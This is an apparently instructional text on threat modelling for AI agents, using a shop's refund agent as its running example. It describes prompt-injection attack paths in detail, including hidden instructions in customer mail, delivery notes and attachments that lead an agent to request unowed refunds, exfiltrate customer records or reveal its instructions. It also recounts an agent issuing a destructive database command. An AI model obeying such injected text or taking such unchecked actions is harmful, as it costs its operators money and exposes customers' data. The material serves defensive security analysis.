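Ranking the threats is the least settled step. Microsoft once used DREAD, in which analysts score each threat for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then average the scores. In *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, Mauri and Damiani (2022) applied DREAD to a system that predicts equipment failures at solar plants. Tampering with the training data scored 7 for damage but only 2 each for reproducibility and affected users, and averaged 4.4. The other two threats they scored averaged 4.0 and 5.2, so all three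 were rated medium risk. Mauri and Damiani recommend DREAD only for quick preliminary assessments, because the ratings are subjective. Shostack objects that DREAD adds numbers without defining their scales, which makes a judgement look like a calculation.

A threat's rank also depends on the system around it. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) gives a threat that wastes a language model's processing a higher severity score in a scenario where the attacker needs no special privileges. The shop could rank threats to the refund agent by the three losses its owners declared. The forged approval would rank high because it leads directly to a payment the shop does not owe. STRIDE has no step for declaring losses, so a team that hasn't already declared them will have to do so here.

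### A summary that arrives intact

The false claim about a damaged parcel is a harder test. The approver believes it because it is in the agent's summary. The flow that carries the summary has prompts for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Shostack's chart defines tampering as modifying data or code, but the approver received exactly what the agent wrote. Nobody read the summary on the way or delayed it either. The approver has prompts for spoofing and repudiation, and neither covers a genuine approver who has been misled. An analyst who applies the definitions strictly could complete all these prompts without finding the scenario.

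Nagaraja and colleagues use the tampering label broadly, applying it to prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a model's instructions. They also apply it to a plan that is correctly formatted but unsafe, even if nobody has compromised the model. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agents' source code, distinguishes two kinds of tampering. In one, untrusted text enters the prompt and passes for an instruction. In the other, harmful data goes from the model to a tool. Each needs its own safeguard, because cleaning the text before it enters the prompt does not check what the model sends out.

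With this reading, the analyst would record the customer's mail as tampering with the agent, and perhaps the resulting refund request as well. The likely remedies are a filter on incoming mail and a check on outgoing requests, but the approver would still rely on the summary. To notice this reliance, the analyst has to follow the false summary to the approver. Hernan and colleagues advise against getting too caught up in follow-up consequences. That is sensible with 55 prompts to cover, but it could end the analysis before it reaches the approver. Shostack acknowledged in 2008 that modelling people was very difficult, and that failing to do it led to problems such as phishing.

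The broader reading also makes STRIDE labels less useful. A label is valuable partly because it suggests a kind of remedy. For tampering, a digital signature is a good remedy when someone might alter a message in transit, but it is useless against a false summary, because the agent would sign that like any other message. If tampering includes everything from an altered message to a model's accidental error, the analyst has to work out the remedy separately each time.

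### Versions for machine learning

Microsoft presents STRIDE-per-element as a way for developers with relatively little training to produce competent threat models, but *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) describes methods like STRIDE as demanding significant manual effort and expert knowledge. Learned components increase the need for expertise. Shostack wrote in his blog post *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020) that he would not generally expect a STRIDE analysis to uncover perturbation attacks unless the analysts had special training. These attacks make a small change to an input, such as adding noise to an X-ray image, so that a model gives a different answer. Shostack counts this as tampering, which is a STRIDE category, but an analyst who has never heard of the attack may think only of someone swapping the image.

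Jaal and Bahsi did find this kind of attack in their healthcare system, and classified it as tampering with the query that carries patient data to the model. Of the 18 threats they identified to the machine-learning parts, eight were specific to machine learning and ten were conventional. But they were already familiar with attacks on machine learning and used published lists of them. This is consistent with Shostack's remark, since they drew on what they knew to find the attack and used STRIDE to work out where it applied.

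Mauri and Damiani's version, STRIDE-AI, gives the analyst more help with the learned component. It starts from assets, such as raw data, labels, trained models and the settings used in training. For each one, the analyst asks what it is for and how it could fail, using questions from a method that engineers use to study equipment failures. The analyst then decides which security properties the failure would violate and reads off the matching STRIDE threats. Mauri and Damiani redefine the six properties for machine learning:

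- **Authenticity:** the model verifiably produced the output.
- **Integrity:** unauthorised parties cannot change or add to information at any stage of the model's life.
- **Non-repudiation:** nobody can deny that the model produced the output.
- **Confidentiality:** using the model reveals only its input and output.
- **Availability:** the model gives useful outputs, clearly different from random noise.
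- **Authorisation:** only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive the outputs.

They define confidentiality more precisely for training data. Let *F* be a model trained on a dataset *f*, and let *F′* be a second model trained on *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}, where a random entry *r* replaces one entry *e*. The dataset is confidential if, for every entry *e*, observing *F* reveals no more about *e* than observing *F′* does. A model that answers by looking up the nearest training example fails this test because its training data is part of the model. If the shop had trained its agent on old claims, the analyst would use this definition to ask whether a customer could extract someone else's claim by writing ordinary mail.

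The solar-plant system shows the benefit of following an asset through its life. Devices at the plants sign the sensor readings, so an attacker cannot easily insert false ones. But the company adds the training labels later, on its own platform, so the signatures do not protect them. An attacker could switch the labels so that the model learns to make wrong predictions. An analyst who looked only at the signed readings might have considered the training data safe.

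The new definitions help less with the misled approver. The agent did produce the false summary, so the output is authentic in Mauri and Damiani's sense, and the customer was authorised to send mail. Jaal and Bahsi also say that STRIDE-AI doesn't clearly link the diagram to the threats, and that its method of studying failures is complex for security staff who don't know it.

*STRIDE-AI* (2026), a different framework with the same name, redefines the STRIDE categories so that tampering means poisoning data or models and information disclosure means recovering training data through queries. A team that used only these definitions on the refund agent could overlook the employee copying the order database, because that threat doesn't involve the model.

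*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original six types and adds a seventh, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. This category includes prompt injection, poisoned context, unsafe use of tools and subverted reasoning. With the extra letter, even an analyst new to the field would consider instructions hidden in customer mail to the refund agent, and would not have to stretch the meaning of tampering to cover them. But none of the category's examples involves a person who trusts the agent's account, so an analyst could still overlook the approver.

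Bandara and colleagues also automated the analysis with diagram-reading models, which they trained on about 1,200 synthetic examples. Before this training, one model found only prompt injection in a sample diagram. Afterwards, it also found poisoned context and unsafe tool use. They call the system accurate but support this with training curves and sample outputs, not with the share of threats it finds or the number of false alarms.

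### Following an attack across boundaries

Nagaraja and colleagues kept STRIDE's threat types but changed the procedure. They first applied STRIDE-per-interaction at six places where data or physical action crosses a boundary around the robot or its server. Because this would show the threats at each crossing but not how an attack at one could cause harm at another, they added a separate step. They traced three attacks from where they enter the system to an unsafe movement by the robot.

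The shortest attack chain begins with a harmful instruction typed into the user interface. The server combines it with other information and sends it to the language model, which returns an unsafe plan. The server turns the plan into commands, and the robot carries them out. Tracing the whole path showed that no component between the user and the robot independently checks whether a plan is safe. In the second chain, an attacker puts written text in front of a camera, and the software that describes the scene turns it into an instruction to the model. In the third, a compromised outside service feeds instructions to the model through a tool that the provider runs, so the robot's own server has no record of them. Published attacks support each chain, but Nagaraja and colleagues did not test the chains on a physical robot.

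Tracing also works on the refund agent. The analyst follows the hidden text from the customer's mail into the case summary, then through the approval to the payment, and asks at each step who or what checks the text's claim against an independent source. No step includes such a check, so the analyst can see that the approver depends on the summary. A STRIDE review that adds this tracing can therefore reach the same system-level scenario as STPA-Sec.

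However, all three robot chains begin with an attacker. If a customer forgets about a refund and asks for it again, the shop pays twice even though there is no attack for the analyst to trace.

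## How to build attack trees and work through an attack catalogue

Nagaraja and colleagues traced attacks on their robot forwards, from the point of entry to the harm. An analyst building an attack tree works backwards. They write down what the attacker wants, ask what would have to happen for the attacker to get it, and ask the same about each answer until the steps are small enough to judge. An analyst reviewing a catalogue does not need a goal, because they start from the recorded attacks.

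### From a goal to a number

The root of an attack tree should be one outcome that the owners want to prevent. The refund agent's first loss is paying money that the shop does not owe, so the root of the first tree is "an attacker obtains a refund that the shop does not owe". The other two losses need their own trees, because an attacker who wants customer data, for example, takes different steps. A root such as "an attacker compromises the agent" would exclude every route that avoids the agent, such as stealing the approver's password.

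This is a small tree for the refund, with invented values:

- An attacker obtains a refund that the shop does not owe (OR)
  - The attacker gets a false claim past the model and the approver (AND)
    - The attacker's mail misleads the model: 0.2
    - The approver passes the false claim: 0.3
  - The attacker steals the approver's password and uses it to approve a false claim: 0.02

The analyst could split the "stolen password" node further into phishing, guessing and buying the password from a criminal. This is worth doing only if the shop would defend against each one differently, or can estimate the parts more accurately than the whole.

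Each value is the probability that one attempt succeeds. Two formulas carry the values up the tree if the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at another:

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The OR formula subtracts the probability that every route fails from 1, since the attacker fails only if every route fails. In the refund tree, the false claim gets through with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The root's probability is then 1 − (0.94 × 0.98), or about 0.079. Adding the branch probabilities, 0.06 and 0.02, would give nearly the same answer here, but in a tree with many likely branches the sum could exceed 1.

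The rules for combining values depend on what the values measure. If they are costs to the attacker, the analyst adds them under an AND node and takes the lowest one under an OR node.

The chance of success also depends on the number of attempts, and a customer can send ten false claims almost as easily as one. If each claim had an independent 0.06 chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 0.46. The claims are unlikely to be independent, though. An approver who has refused one odd claim may look harder at the next, and a wording that misleads the model once will probably do so again.

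The shop could estimate the first value by sending test emails to the agent, and the second by mixing false claims into the approver's real cases. It has no comparable test for a stolen password, so the 0.02 would be a guess.

### When one step changes the next

Suppose the shop got the 0.3 by testing the approver on false claims with the customers' mail attached. In daily work the approver sees only the agent's case summary, and if the agent has been misled, that summary describes damage and photographs. The approver might then pass eight out of ten false claims.

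The AND formula has to change to allow for this:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Here A is the event that the mail misleads the model, and B is the event that the approver passes the claim. The false claim now gets through with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the probability at the root rises to 1 − (0.84 × 0.98), or about 0.177. That is more than twice the first answer, although the tree has the same shape.

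An analyst can record the dependence by rewording one step as "the approver passes the claim after reading a misled agent's summary". This wording makes clear which probability to estimate, but the analyst can write it only if they already know what the approver sees. An analyst using STPA-Sec finds this out when listing what each controller must know and what information reaches it, whereas the procedure for building an attack tree has no such step.

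Missing the dependence also distorts the choice of defence:

| Defence | Total if the steps are independent | Total if the approver relies on the summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.079 | 0.177 |
| Prevent the use of a stolen password | 0.060 | 0.160 |
| Filter that halves the chance of misleading the model | 0.049 | 0.098 |
| Screen that shows the approver the original mail | No change | 0.079 |
| Filter and screen together | 0.049 | 0.049 |

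An analyst who assumed independence would buy the filter and expect a total of 0.049. The real total would be 0.098, higher than that analyst's estimate for the shop with no defences. The screen is the best single defence in the last column, but it would look worthless to this analyst because the first tree assumes the approver can already see the mail.

### Adding defences to the tree

In an attack-defence tree, the analyst attaches each defence to the step it makes harder. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) built three such trees for a healthcare assistant that answers patients and clinicians, retrieves health records, and calls on outside services such as translators. They first listed separate threats by applying STRIDE to the assistant's data-flow diagram and combining the results with entries from ATLAS and the OWASP list. The trees connect those threats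 into paths to three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and cutting off access to them.

Each path starts with preconditions that give the attacker a foothold, followed by the attack itself. For prompt injection aimed at medical procedures, any of five footholds is enough: a hijacked account, an infected device, a malicious authorised user, a stolen access key or an intercepted connection. The attacker then delivers the harmful instruction directly or hides it in outside content.

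Nagaraja and Bahsi used the exploitability score from CVSS, a standard scale for rating software flaws, instead of probabilities. The score is 8.22 multiplied by four factors: how close the attacker must be, how complicated the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a legitimate user has to take part. A higher score means an easier attack. For each step, they used scores from similar published software flaws. An OR node takes the highest score below it, because the attacker will choose the easiest way, and an AND node takes the lowest, because the hardest step limits the attacker.

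They then recalculated the prompt-injection path with different sets of defences. The last column adds a fixed value for harm to patients and has a maximum of 10.

| Defences | Exploitability of the path | Overall severity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Protect users' devices | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Clean up prompts and separate instructions from data | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Protect against all five footholds | 1.62 | 5.3 |
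| Protect against all five footholds and require human approval of high-impact actions | 1.62 | 5.3 |

The tree shows that protecting only the devices helps less than an engineer might hope, because an attacker can still hijack an account. Human approval has the highest cost level in the study but doesn't change the path's score. It lowers the injection step's score from 2.22 to 1.62, but the footholds already limit the path to 1.62, because an AND node takes the lowest score among its children.

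Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this result useful because it can help a team avoid duplicating controls for the same reduction, and they still recommend human approval as a last resort. But the result follows from the rule for AND, so it is not evidence that approvers stop few attacks. If an approver independently caught half of the remaining attacks, an attack's probability of success would halve, whatever the hardest step was.

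The same rule would hide the approver's dependence on the summary in the refund tree, because the lower value is 0.2 whether 0.2 is compared with 0.3 or with 0.8. The rule is useful when an analyst knows nothing about how the steps affect one another. Two events can't both happen more often than the rarer of them, so 0.2 is an upper limit on the chance that the false claim gets through. The chance is exactly 0.2 if the approver believes every summary from a misled agent.

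Nagaraja and Bahsi do allow for one kind of dependence. If most of the footholds are complicated to obtain, they treat the injection as complicated too. This is a fixed rule about the attacker's working conditions, so it would not reveal what an approver can see.

The scores also do little to separate one attack from another, since 13 of the 15 branches in the three trees scored 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to their choice of serious harms and attacks that work over a network, and advise looking at how much a defence lowers a score instead. But those reductions are judgements about what each defence would do, and nobody checked them by attacking a working assistant.

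The refund agent could not use the strategy that did best in this table, because the shop invites every customer to write, so an attacker needs no foothold to reach the agent. In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) modelled a system with the same problem. A developer who runs a booking service lets OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, answer support mail. The agent can run commands and query the live customer database.

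Van hamme and colleagues first ask how much harm would result if someone disclosed, altered or blocked each of seven assets, and turn the answers into nine scenarios. Each scenario becomes the root of a tree. The next level lists the objectives an attacker must all achieve, the level below that lists techniques that could achieve each objective, and the lowest level lists the specific routes through the system. The techniques come from published catalogues and the routes from a data-flow diagram. They grade likelihood and impact on three-point scales and combine the grades into a risk score from 1 to 9.

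In one scenario, a malicious customer sends a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment. The agent looks up other customers' records and sends them out. The attacker has two objectives, manipulating the agent and getting the data out, and the risk score is 9. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox with no network access leaves the score at 9. The sandbox stops the agent from uploading data with a command, but the agent's messaging tool runs outside it, so the agent can still email the records or put them in the web address of an image that the developer's chat program loads automatically.

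An OR works well here because its branches show which exits remain open after the team closes one. The score falls to 3 only when the developer both restricts whom the agent may email and removes suspicious addresses from its messages. The likelihood of manipulation stays high throughout because the agent has to read customers' mail.

The refund agent would need a different remedy in a tree for the loss of customer data. A list of permitted recipients cannot exclude the attacker, because the agent has to reply to whoever writes to it. The shop could instead verify the identity of the customer making the claim and limit each database query to that customer's orders.

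Two more of the OpenClaw scenarios concern the database. In one, an instruction on a web page makes the agent run a query so large that the booking service stops. Limits on queries reduce the score from 9 to 3. In the other, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, but the agent leaves out the word "unpaid" from the command, so it also cancels paid bookings and the payment program tries to refund them. Giving the agent read-only access reduces the score from 6 to 3.

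A score of 3 is the lowest the scale allows for a high-impact harm, so all three results mean that Van hamme and colleagues judged the remaining likelihood to be low. The results can't show which defence works best. Read-only access would also prevent the agent from carrying out the developer's request correctly. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest asking a person to confirm each change before it takes effect, which would still let the agent carry out the request.

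The cancelled bookings involve no attacker, which shows that a tree can cover more than attacks. Van hamme and colleagues replace "manipulate the agent" with "unexpected behaviour by the agent" and keep the rest of the tree unchanged. The shop could similarly change its root to "the shop pays a refund that it does not owe". The tree could then include a customer who forgets an earlier refund and asks again. Somebody would still have to think of that branch and know that the order record does not show refunds.

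Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that a tree's completeness depends on the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues consulted. They see the structure as useful because it lets the team quickly find the objectives and harms that a new technique affects.

### Working through ATLAS

A catalogue review begins with the current version, because an old copy may lack many of the relevant attacks. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 release. A tactic is an attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as gaining access to a model, and a technique is a way to achieve it. The CyberDefenders guide *What Is MITRE ATLAS? The AI ATT&CK* lists 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in release 2026.05, dated 27 May 2026. The number of techniques therefore grew by about 35 in eight months. Cunningham and Dotter report that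 a single project with industry partners added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and extended the coverage of agents and language models.

Published counts differ partly because some include sub-techniques, the narrower variants of a technique. EC-Council, which certifies security staff, gives 170 techniques, the same as the CyberDefenders total with sub-techniques included. Because a new release comes out every month, reviewers should record which release they used.

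It should also record each technique's identification number, since names can change. For example, the May release has a tactic called AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as building a copy of the model to practise on. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study of attacks on exposed language-model servers, lists AI Attack Adaptation in what appears to be the same position.

The analyst then filters the techniques by what the system exposes. If outsiders can query a model freely, they may be able to copy it or find inputs that fool it. If the owners retrain it on data from users, those users may be able to poison it. If a language model has tools, an injected instruction can lead to a real action. The refund agent reads text from strangers, replies to them, queries a database and requests payments. The drawing does not show whether the shop trains the model on old claims, so the analyst has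 to ask before ruling out poisoning.

MITRE ATLAS also grades techniques by the evidence behind them, with "feasible" meaning shown to work in a research or academic setting. A team short of time could leave feasible techniques until last, but it shouldn't delete them, since researchers often publish an attack before criminals use it.

The analyst then writes each remaining technique as a concrete threat to this system and explains why the others were set aside. *SoK* (2026), a review of prompt-injection attacks, lists ATLAS techniques for language models and agents. Seven of them are enough to show the procedure. One concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents before it answers.

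| ATLAS technique | Applies? | Concrete threat, or reason for setting it aside |
|---|---|---|
| LLM prompt injection (AML.T0051) | Yes | A customer types an instruction into the delivery note when placing an order. Weeks later the agent reads it in the order record and requests a refund |
| Discover LLM system information (AML.T0069) | Yes | A customer gets the agent to repeat its instructions, and learns which claims it accepts without proof |
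| Agentic resource consumption (AML.T0034.002) | Yes | A mail makes the agent query the order database again and again while real claims wait |
| AI agent context poisoning (AML.T0080) | No | The agent keeps no memory from one claim to the next |
| False RAG entry injection (AML.T0071) | No | The agent does not search a collection of documents |
| AI agent tool poisoning (AML.T0110) | No | The shop wrote both tools and takes none from outside |
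| AI agent clickbait (AML.T0100) | No | The agent does not browse the web |

The delivery note is a useful find because it differs from both the edited order record in the STPA-Sec scenarios and the instructions in the customer's mail that the STRIDE review looked at. Here the customer used the order form normally, the database stored the text correctly, and the text would never pass through a filter on incoming mail. An analyst can find this attack just by reading the catalogue's entry on prompt injection and asking which flows bring the agent text that an outsider could have written. These are flow 1, the mail, and flow 4, the order record.

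The second threat is also easy to miss without a list, because it causes no loss by itself. It helps the attacker write a better false claim later. In the refund tree, it would raise the 0.2 assigned to misleading the model.

The reasons in the last four rows are as important as the threats. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) warns that a team will struggle to justify its coverage if it leaves its choice of techniques implicit. Written reasons also help the team see when to reconsider a threat. For example, if the shop gives the agent a memory so that it can recognise regular customers, context poisoning returns to the list. The framework also turns the links between ATLAS techniques and their mitigations into rules that software can rebuild from each new release. People still have to specify what evidence would show that a mitigation is in place,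 because ATLAS describes mitigations without reference to particular technologies.

The team can then look for techniques that several attacks share. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) did this for OpenClaw, the agent in the booking example, by mapping attack patterns to ATLAS and identifying "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. A defence against one of these could interrupt many attacks, much as a defence high in an attack tree can block several branches.

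Some of the refund agent's threats require catalogues other than ATLAS. The stolen password is an ordinary intrusion, which ATT&CK covers in more depth. ATT&CK version 20, released in October 2026, adds techniques that involve AI, so the two catalogues now overlap more (MITRE ATT&CK, *Updates*, 2026). NIST (2026), the American standards institute, published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems in November, with comments open until 18 December. It classifies attacks partly by when they occur in a system's life, which could help a team whose diagram starts at deployment remember the training data.

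The shop cannot tell from a matching entry whether the attack would succeed. Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, which generates attack graphs automatically, point out that ATLAS does not specify model versions or attack procedures. They started a separate database that links each attack to the models researchers had tried it on. Without such evidence, "prompt injection applies" means only that a stranger's text can reach the model. The shop would have to plant instructions in the delivery notes of test orders to find out how often they work.

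### A flaw in one shop's approval process

Catalogue entries have to describe attacks in terms that fit many systems, so even a catalogue with none of the general gaps that trials can measure would not record that this shop's approver reads only the agent's summary. The approver's screen was designed for this shop, and a competitor using the same model may show its approvers the customer's mail.

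A catalogue might still prompt an analyst to check the approver's screen if it has an entry on people who trust an agent's account too readily. Writing each threat out in full also helps. "A hidden instruction makes the agent request a refund" is incomplete because it stops before the payment. An analyst who continues it that far will notice that the approver relies on the summary, just as with tracing in a STRIDE review.

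A customer who deliberately claims the same refund twice is harder to match to a catalogue entry. Suppose the parcel really was damaged, and the second mail describes the damage truthfully without mentioning the first refund. The mail contains no hidden instruction and the model summarises it correctly, so ATLAS has no obvious technique for it. ATT&CK doesn't help either, because nobody has broken into anything. MITRE's fraud catalogue, the Fight Fraud Framework, would be a better place to look. But an entry on repeated claims could only prompt the analyst to ask whether the shop's order records show earlier refunds, and the analyst would have to open a record to find out.

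## How to count and match what two methods find

The analyses of the refund agent have produced 16 cells in an STPA-Sec table, 55 STRIDE prompts, an attack tree with three leaves and seven rows from ATLAS. These numbers are no basis for ranking the methods, because the entries differ in kind and size. One cell may lead to several scenarios, while a prompt may lead to no threat. A leaf is a single step that may do no harm by itself, and one ATLAS technique may apply in several parts of the system.

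The unit of counting affects the result even within one method. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had students apply STRIDE to a news publisher's digital distribution system. A team's diagram had 214 applicable threats on average when each threat was counted at every part of the diagram it applied to, but only about 60 when each kind of threat was counted once. The ten teams in the main study found 21 correct threats on average, which is about a third of the shorter list or a tenth of the longer one. The researchers used the shorter list because the students had deliberately avoided repeating a threat for every similar data flow.

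### Running a fair trial

The experiments that best show how to compare threat-analysis methods were run on conventional systems and did not include STPA-Sec, but most of their design would carry over to STPA-Sec and machine-learning systems.

Every team should start from the same description of the system, with the same boundary. The description should not include a finished data-flow diagram or control structure, because drawing that model is one team's first task. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues did this in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, which compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE at two automotive companies. In eSTRIDE, analysts first decide which assets matter most and then concentrate on those. Each company described one of its own systems in text and technical diagrams, and two teams drew their own models from those documents. For the refund agent, the description would have to state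 whether the developers and the training data are in scope. Otherwise the team that happens to include them will seem to have the better method.

The teams should work separately so that one method's findings do not influence the other's. *A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method* (Carreras Guzman, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used two independent teams for this reason to analyse a conceptual autonomous ship. But with only one team per method, a difference in results could come from the method or the team. Mbaka and Tuma randomly assigned 45 students to one of the two STRIDE variants and then to a partner. Under each variant, the number of correct threats per team ranged from zero to ten, while the two averages differed by only 0.6. A trial with one team per variant could therefore have favoured either variant by a wide margin.

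*Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation*, a study of a safety method, gives another reason to use several analysts. Individual participants did poorly compared with an expert analysis, but their pooled results were much better.

If there are too few people for that, each team can use both methods on different parts of the system. Labunets (2016), in *Security Risk Assessment Methods*, did this with a smart electricity grid. Participants had, for example, one task on network security and another on web applications and databases. This evens out differences in skill without asking anyone to analyse the same thing twice. Labunets also found that experienced professionals who thought they recognised a scenario would hand in answers from earlier jobs without using the assigned method. In later experiments, participants therefore had to explain in their reports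 how the method had led to their results.

Each team should log its time by stage. Tuma and colleagues timed the drawing, analysis and ranking separately and left out coffee breaks. The log should also cover writing up, which took Scandariato's students about as long as finding the threats. It should record person-hours, because teams can differ in size. At one company in Tuma's study, the eSTRIDE team had four members and the STRIDE team had three.

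### One form for every entry

Before anyone can match the lists, someone has to put the entries into a common form. For each scenario, the form should give who acts, through what, and to which loss. A fourth field, for the check that was missing or failed, helps to separate component attacks from system-level scenarios. Here are three entries for the refund agent:

| Field | STPA-Sec | STRIDE | ATLAS |
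|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Through what | Instruction in the mail, false case summary, approval | Instruction in the mail, manipulated agent | Instruction in the delivery note, order record, refund request |
| To which loss | Money the shop does not owe | Money the shop does not owe | Money the shop does not owe |
| Missing check | The approver cannot see the mail | Not stated | Not stated |

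The STPA-Sec and STRIDE entries match only in part, so the count needs a category for partial matches. Both entries involve the same attacker and the same mail, but only the STPA-Sec entry identifies the approver's reliance on the summary. Recording a full match would credit the STRIDE team with something it did not write down, while recording no match would hide that both teams found the injected instruction.

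Whoever fills in the form must not improve the entries, and must leave missing information blank. The loss is a reasonable exception, because an assessor can add it to a STRIDE entry from a list that the organisers fixed beforehand. The form must also accept "no attacker" in the first field. Otherwise the comparison will exclude scenarios such as a customer forgetting an earlier refund and asking again, and STPA-Sec will lose some of the scenarios that its supporters value most.

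Two people should then match the entries independently, without knowing which method produced them. This requires removing telltale words such as "spoofing" and "unsafe control action" from the entries. They should decide the matching rule before seeing the lists, and report how often they disagreed and which matches they finally agreed on.

In a study by Scandariato and colleagues, two experts independently marked the students' threats and disagreed on fewer than 4% of 260, but they were checking the threats against a fixed catalogue. Tuma and colleagues matched threats by their place in the diagram, their STRIDE category and their description. That works for comparing two versions of STRIDE, but an STPA-Sec scenario has no STRIDE category and may span much of the diagram.

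Research on usability, or how easily people can use a product, shows that matching can be unreliable. In *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions*, Hornbaek and Frokjaer (2008) had 52 novice evaluators each use one of four techniques to match the same set of problems. In one technique, evaluators grouped problems with similar solutions. In another, they considered what the product's owner should fix first. The matches and the number of unique problems differed between techniques.

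In *Comparison of evaluation methods using structured usability problem reports*, Lavery, Cockton and Atkinson proposed a structured report form because they found existing ways of matching predicted usability problems to observed ones insufficiently rigorous. Vermeeren (2008), in *Usability problem reports for comparative studies*, later reported that a structured method of analysis made individual analysts more consistent but did not increase agreement between laboratories. The method did make it easier to trace a finding back to the original observation and see where analysts had used judgement.

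### Forty, thirty and twelve

Suppose a team using method A lists 40 scenarios, a team using method B lists 30, and 12 scenarios match. These numbers are invented but plausible. At one company in Tuma's study, the teams found 40 and 32 correct threats, with 14 in common.

The two invented lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different scenarios. Only team A found 28 of them, and only team B found 18. These counts are not enough to conclude that A's method is better or that the 18 scenarios B adds are useful.

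Now suppose that team A worked flow by flow. Of the 28 scenarios that only it found, eight say that someone could read a message, each on a different flow, and another eight say that someone could flood a flow. Five of the 12 matches say that someone could alter an unsigned message, again on different flows. Merging each group into one entry gives different totals:

| | Before merging | After merging |
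|---|---|---|
| Listed by A | 40 | 22 |
| Listed by B | 30 | 26 |
| Found by both | 12 | 8 |
| Found only by A | 28 | 14 |
| Found only by B | 18 | 18 |
| Different scenarios in all | 58 | 40 |

B is now ahead, although neither team's findings have changed. Merging is fair if one change, such as encrypting all the flows, would deal with the whole group, but less fair if the flows have different owners who would each have to make the change.

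The rule could also work against STPA-Sec. If the assessors merge scenarios with the same remedy, a false case summary becomes a single entry, whether a hidden instruction, a corrupt employee or the model's own error produced it. A trial's report should therefore include the unmerged lists and the totals under at least two merging rules. If the same method has the highest total under every rule, the choice of unit probably did not decide the result.

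Counting only high-priority threats can also change the result of a comparison. The paired teams in Tuma's study found similar numbers of threats, but across the two companies the eSTRIDE teams found 23 high-priority threats and the STRIDE teams found ten. The same people should set priorities for both lists, because raters can disagree. At the company with less security experience, the STRIDE team's priorities matched the experimenters' for only 32% of its threats.

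### Estimating what neither team found

The overlap between two methods' findings can suggest how many scenarios exist in all. The technique, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. A biologist marks the animals in one catch, releases them and counts how many of them turn up in the next. According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), using it with two inspectors requires only the number of defects that each found and the other missed, and the number that both found.

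In the invented example, team B found 12 of A's 40 scenarios, or 30%. If A's list is a fair sample of everything there is to find, B has found about 30% of the total. Since B found 30 scenarios, the total should be about 100:

N ≈ (listed by A × listed by B) / found by both = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two teams together found 58 different scenarios, so about 42 would remain to be found. The estimated total is very sensitive to the matching. If a stricter assessor accepted only eight matches, the number of different scenarios found would rise from 58 to 62, but the estimated total would rise from about 100 to 150.

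It also assumes that the searches are independent, so that A finding a scenario makes it neither more nor less likely that B will. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* sorts the available models by whether inspectors may differ in skill and whether defects may differ in how easy they are to find. The simple formula lets A be better than B, but treats every scenario as equally easy for a given team to find. Methods designed to direct attention to different places break this assumption. Suppose that only 80 scenarios exist, and the teams find them like this:

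| Kind of scenario | Exist | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-level scenarios | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| Component attacks | 40 | 8 | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 80 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

Within each kind, the searches are independent. For example, Team B finds a quarter of all system-level scenarios and a quarter of those on A's list. But the totals are again 40, 30 and 12, so the formula still gives 100 when the true number is 80. The overlap is small because the teams looked in different places, but in the formula a small overlap implies that many scenarios remain undiscovered.

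Reviewers sometimes divide the work like this on purpose. In *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, Regnell, Runeson and Thelin describe a technique in which reviewers read a document as a user, a designer or a tester would, on the assumption that each perspective reveals different defects. If it does, the reviewers' findings will overlap little, however many defects the document contains.

The estimate can also be too low. If some defects are obvious to everyone, the overlap is large and the formula gives a small total. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that software inspections do not fully meet the assumptions and that the result is an underestimate. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* finds no model accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. If the shared description leaves out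 the training data, neither team can find the scenarios that involve it, so the estimate stays the same however many of them there are.

An estimate of 100 from two methods is therefore at best a reason to keep looking. The count of 58 is more useful because it gives a minimum, provided that the scenarios are distinct and could really happen.

### Precision and recall

A team can lengthen its list by including scenarios that could not happen. Precision is the share of a team's entries that are correct, and recall is the share of the scenarios on a reference list that the team found:

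Precision = correct entries / all entries listed

Recall = reference scenarios found / all reference scenarios

If assessors reject 10 of method A's 40 scenarios, A's precision is 0.75. If the reference list has 50 scenarios and A found 20 of them, its recall is 0.4.

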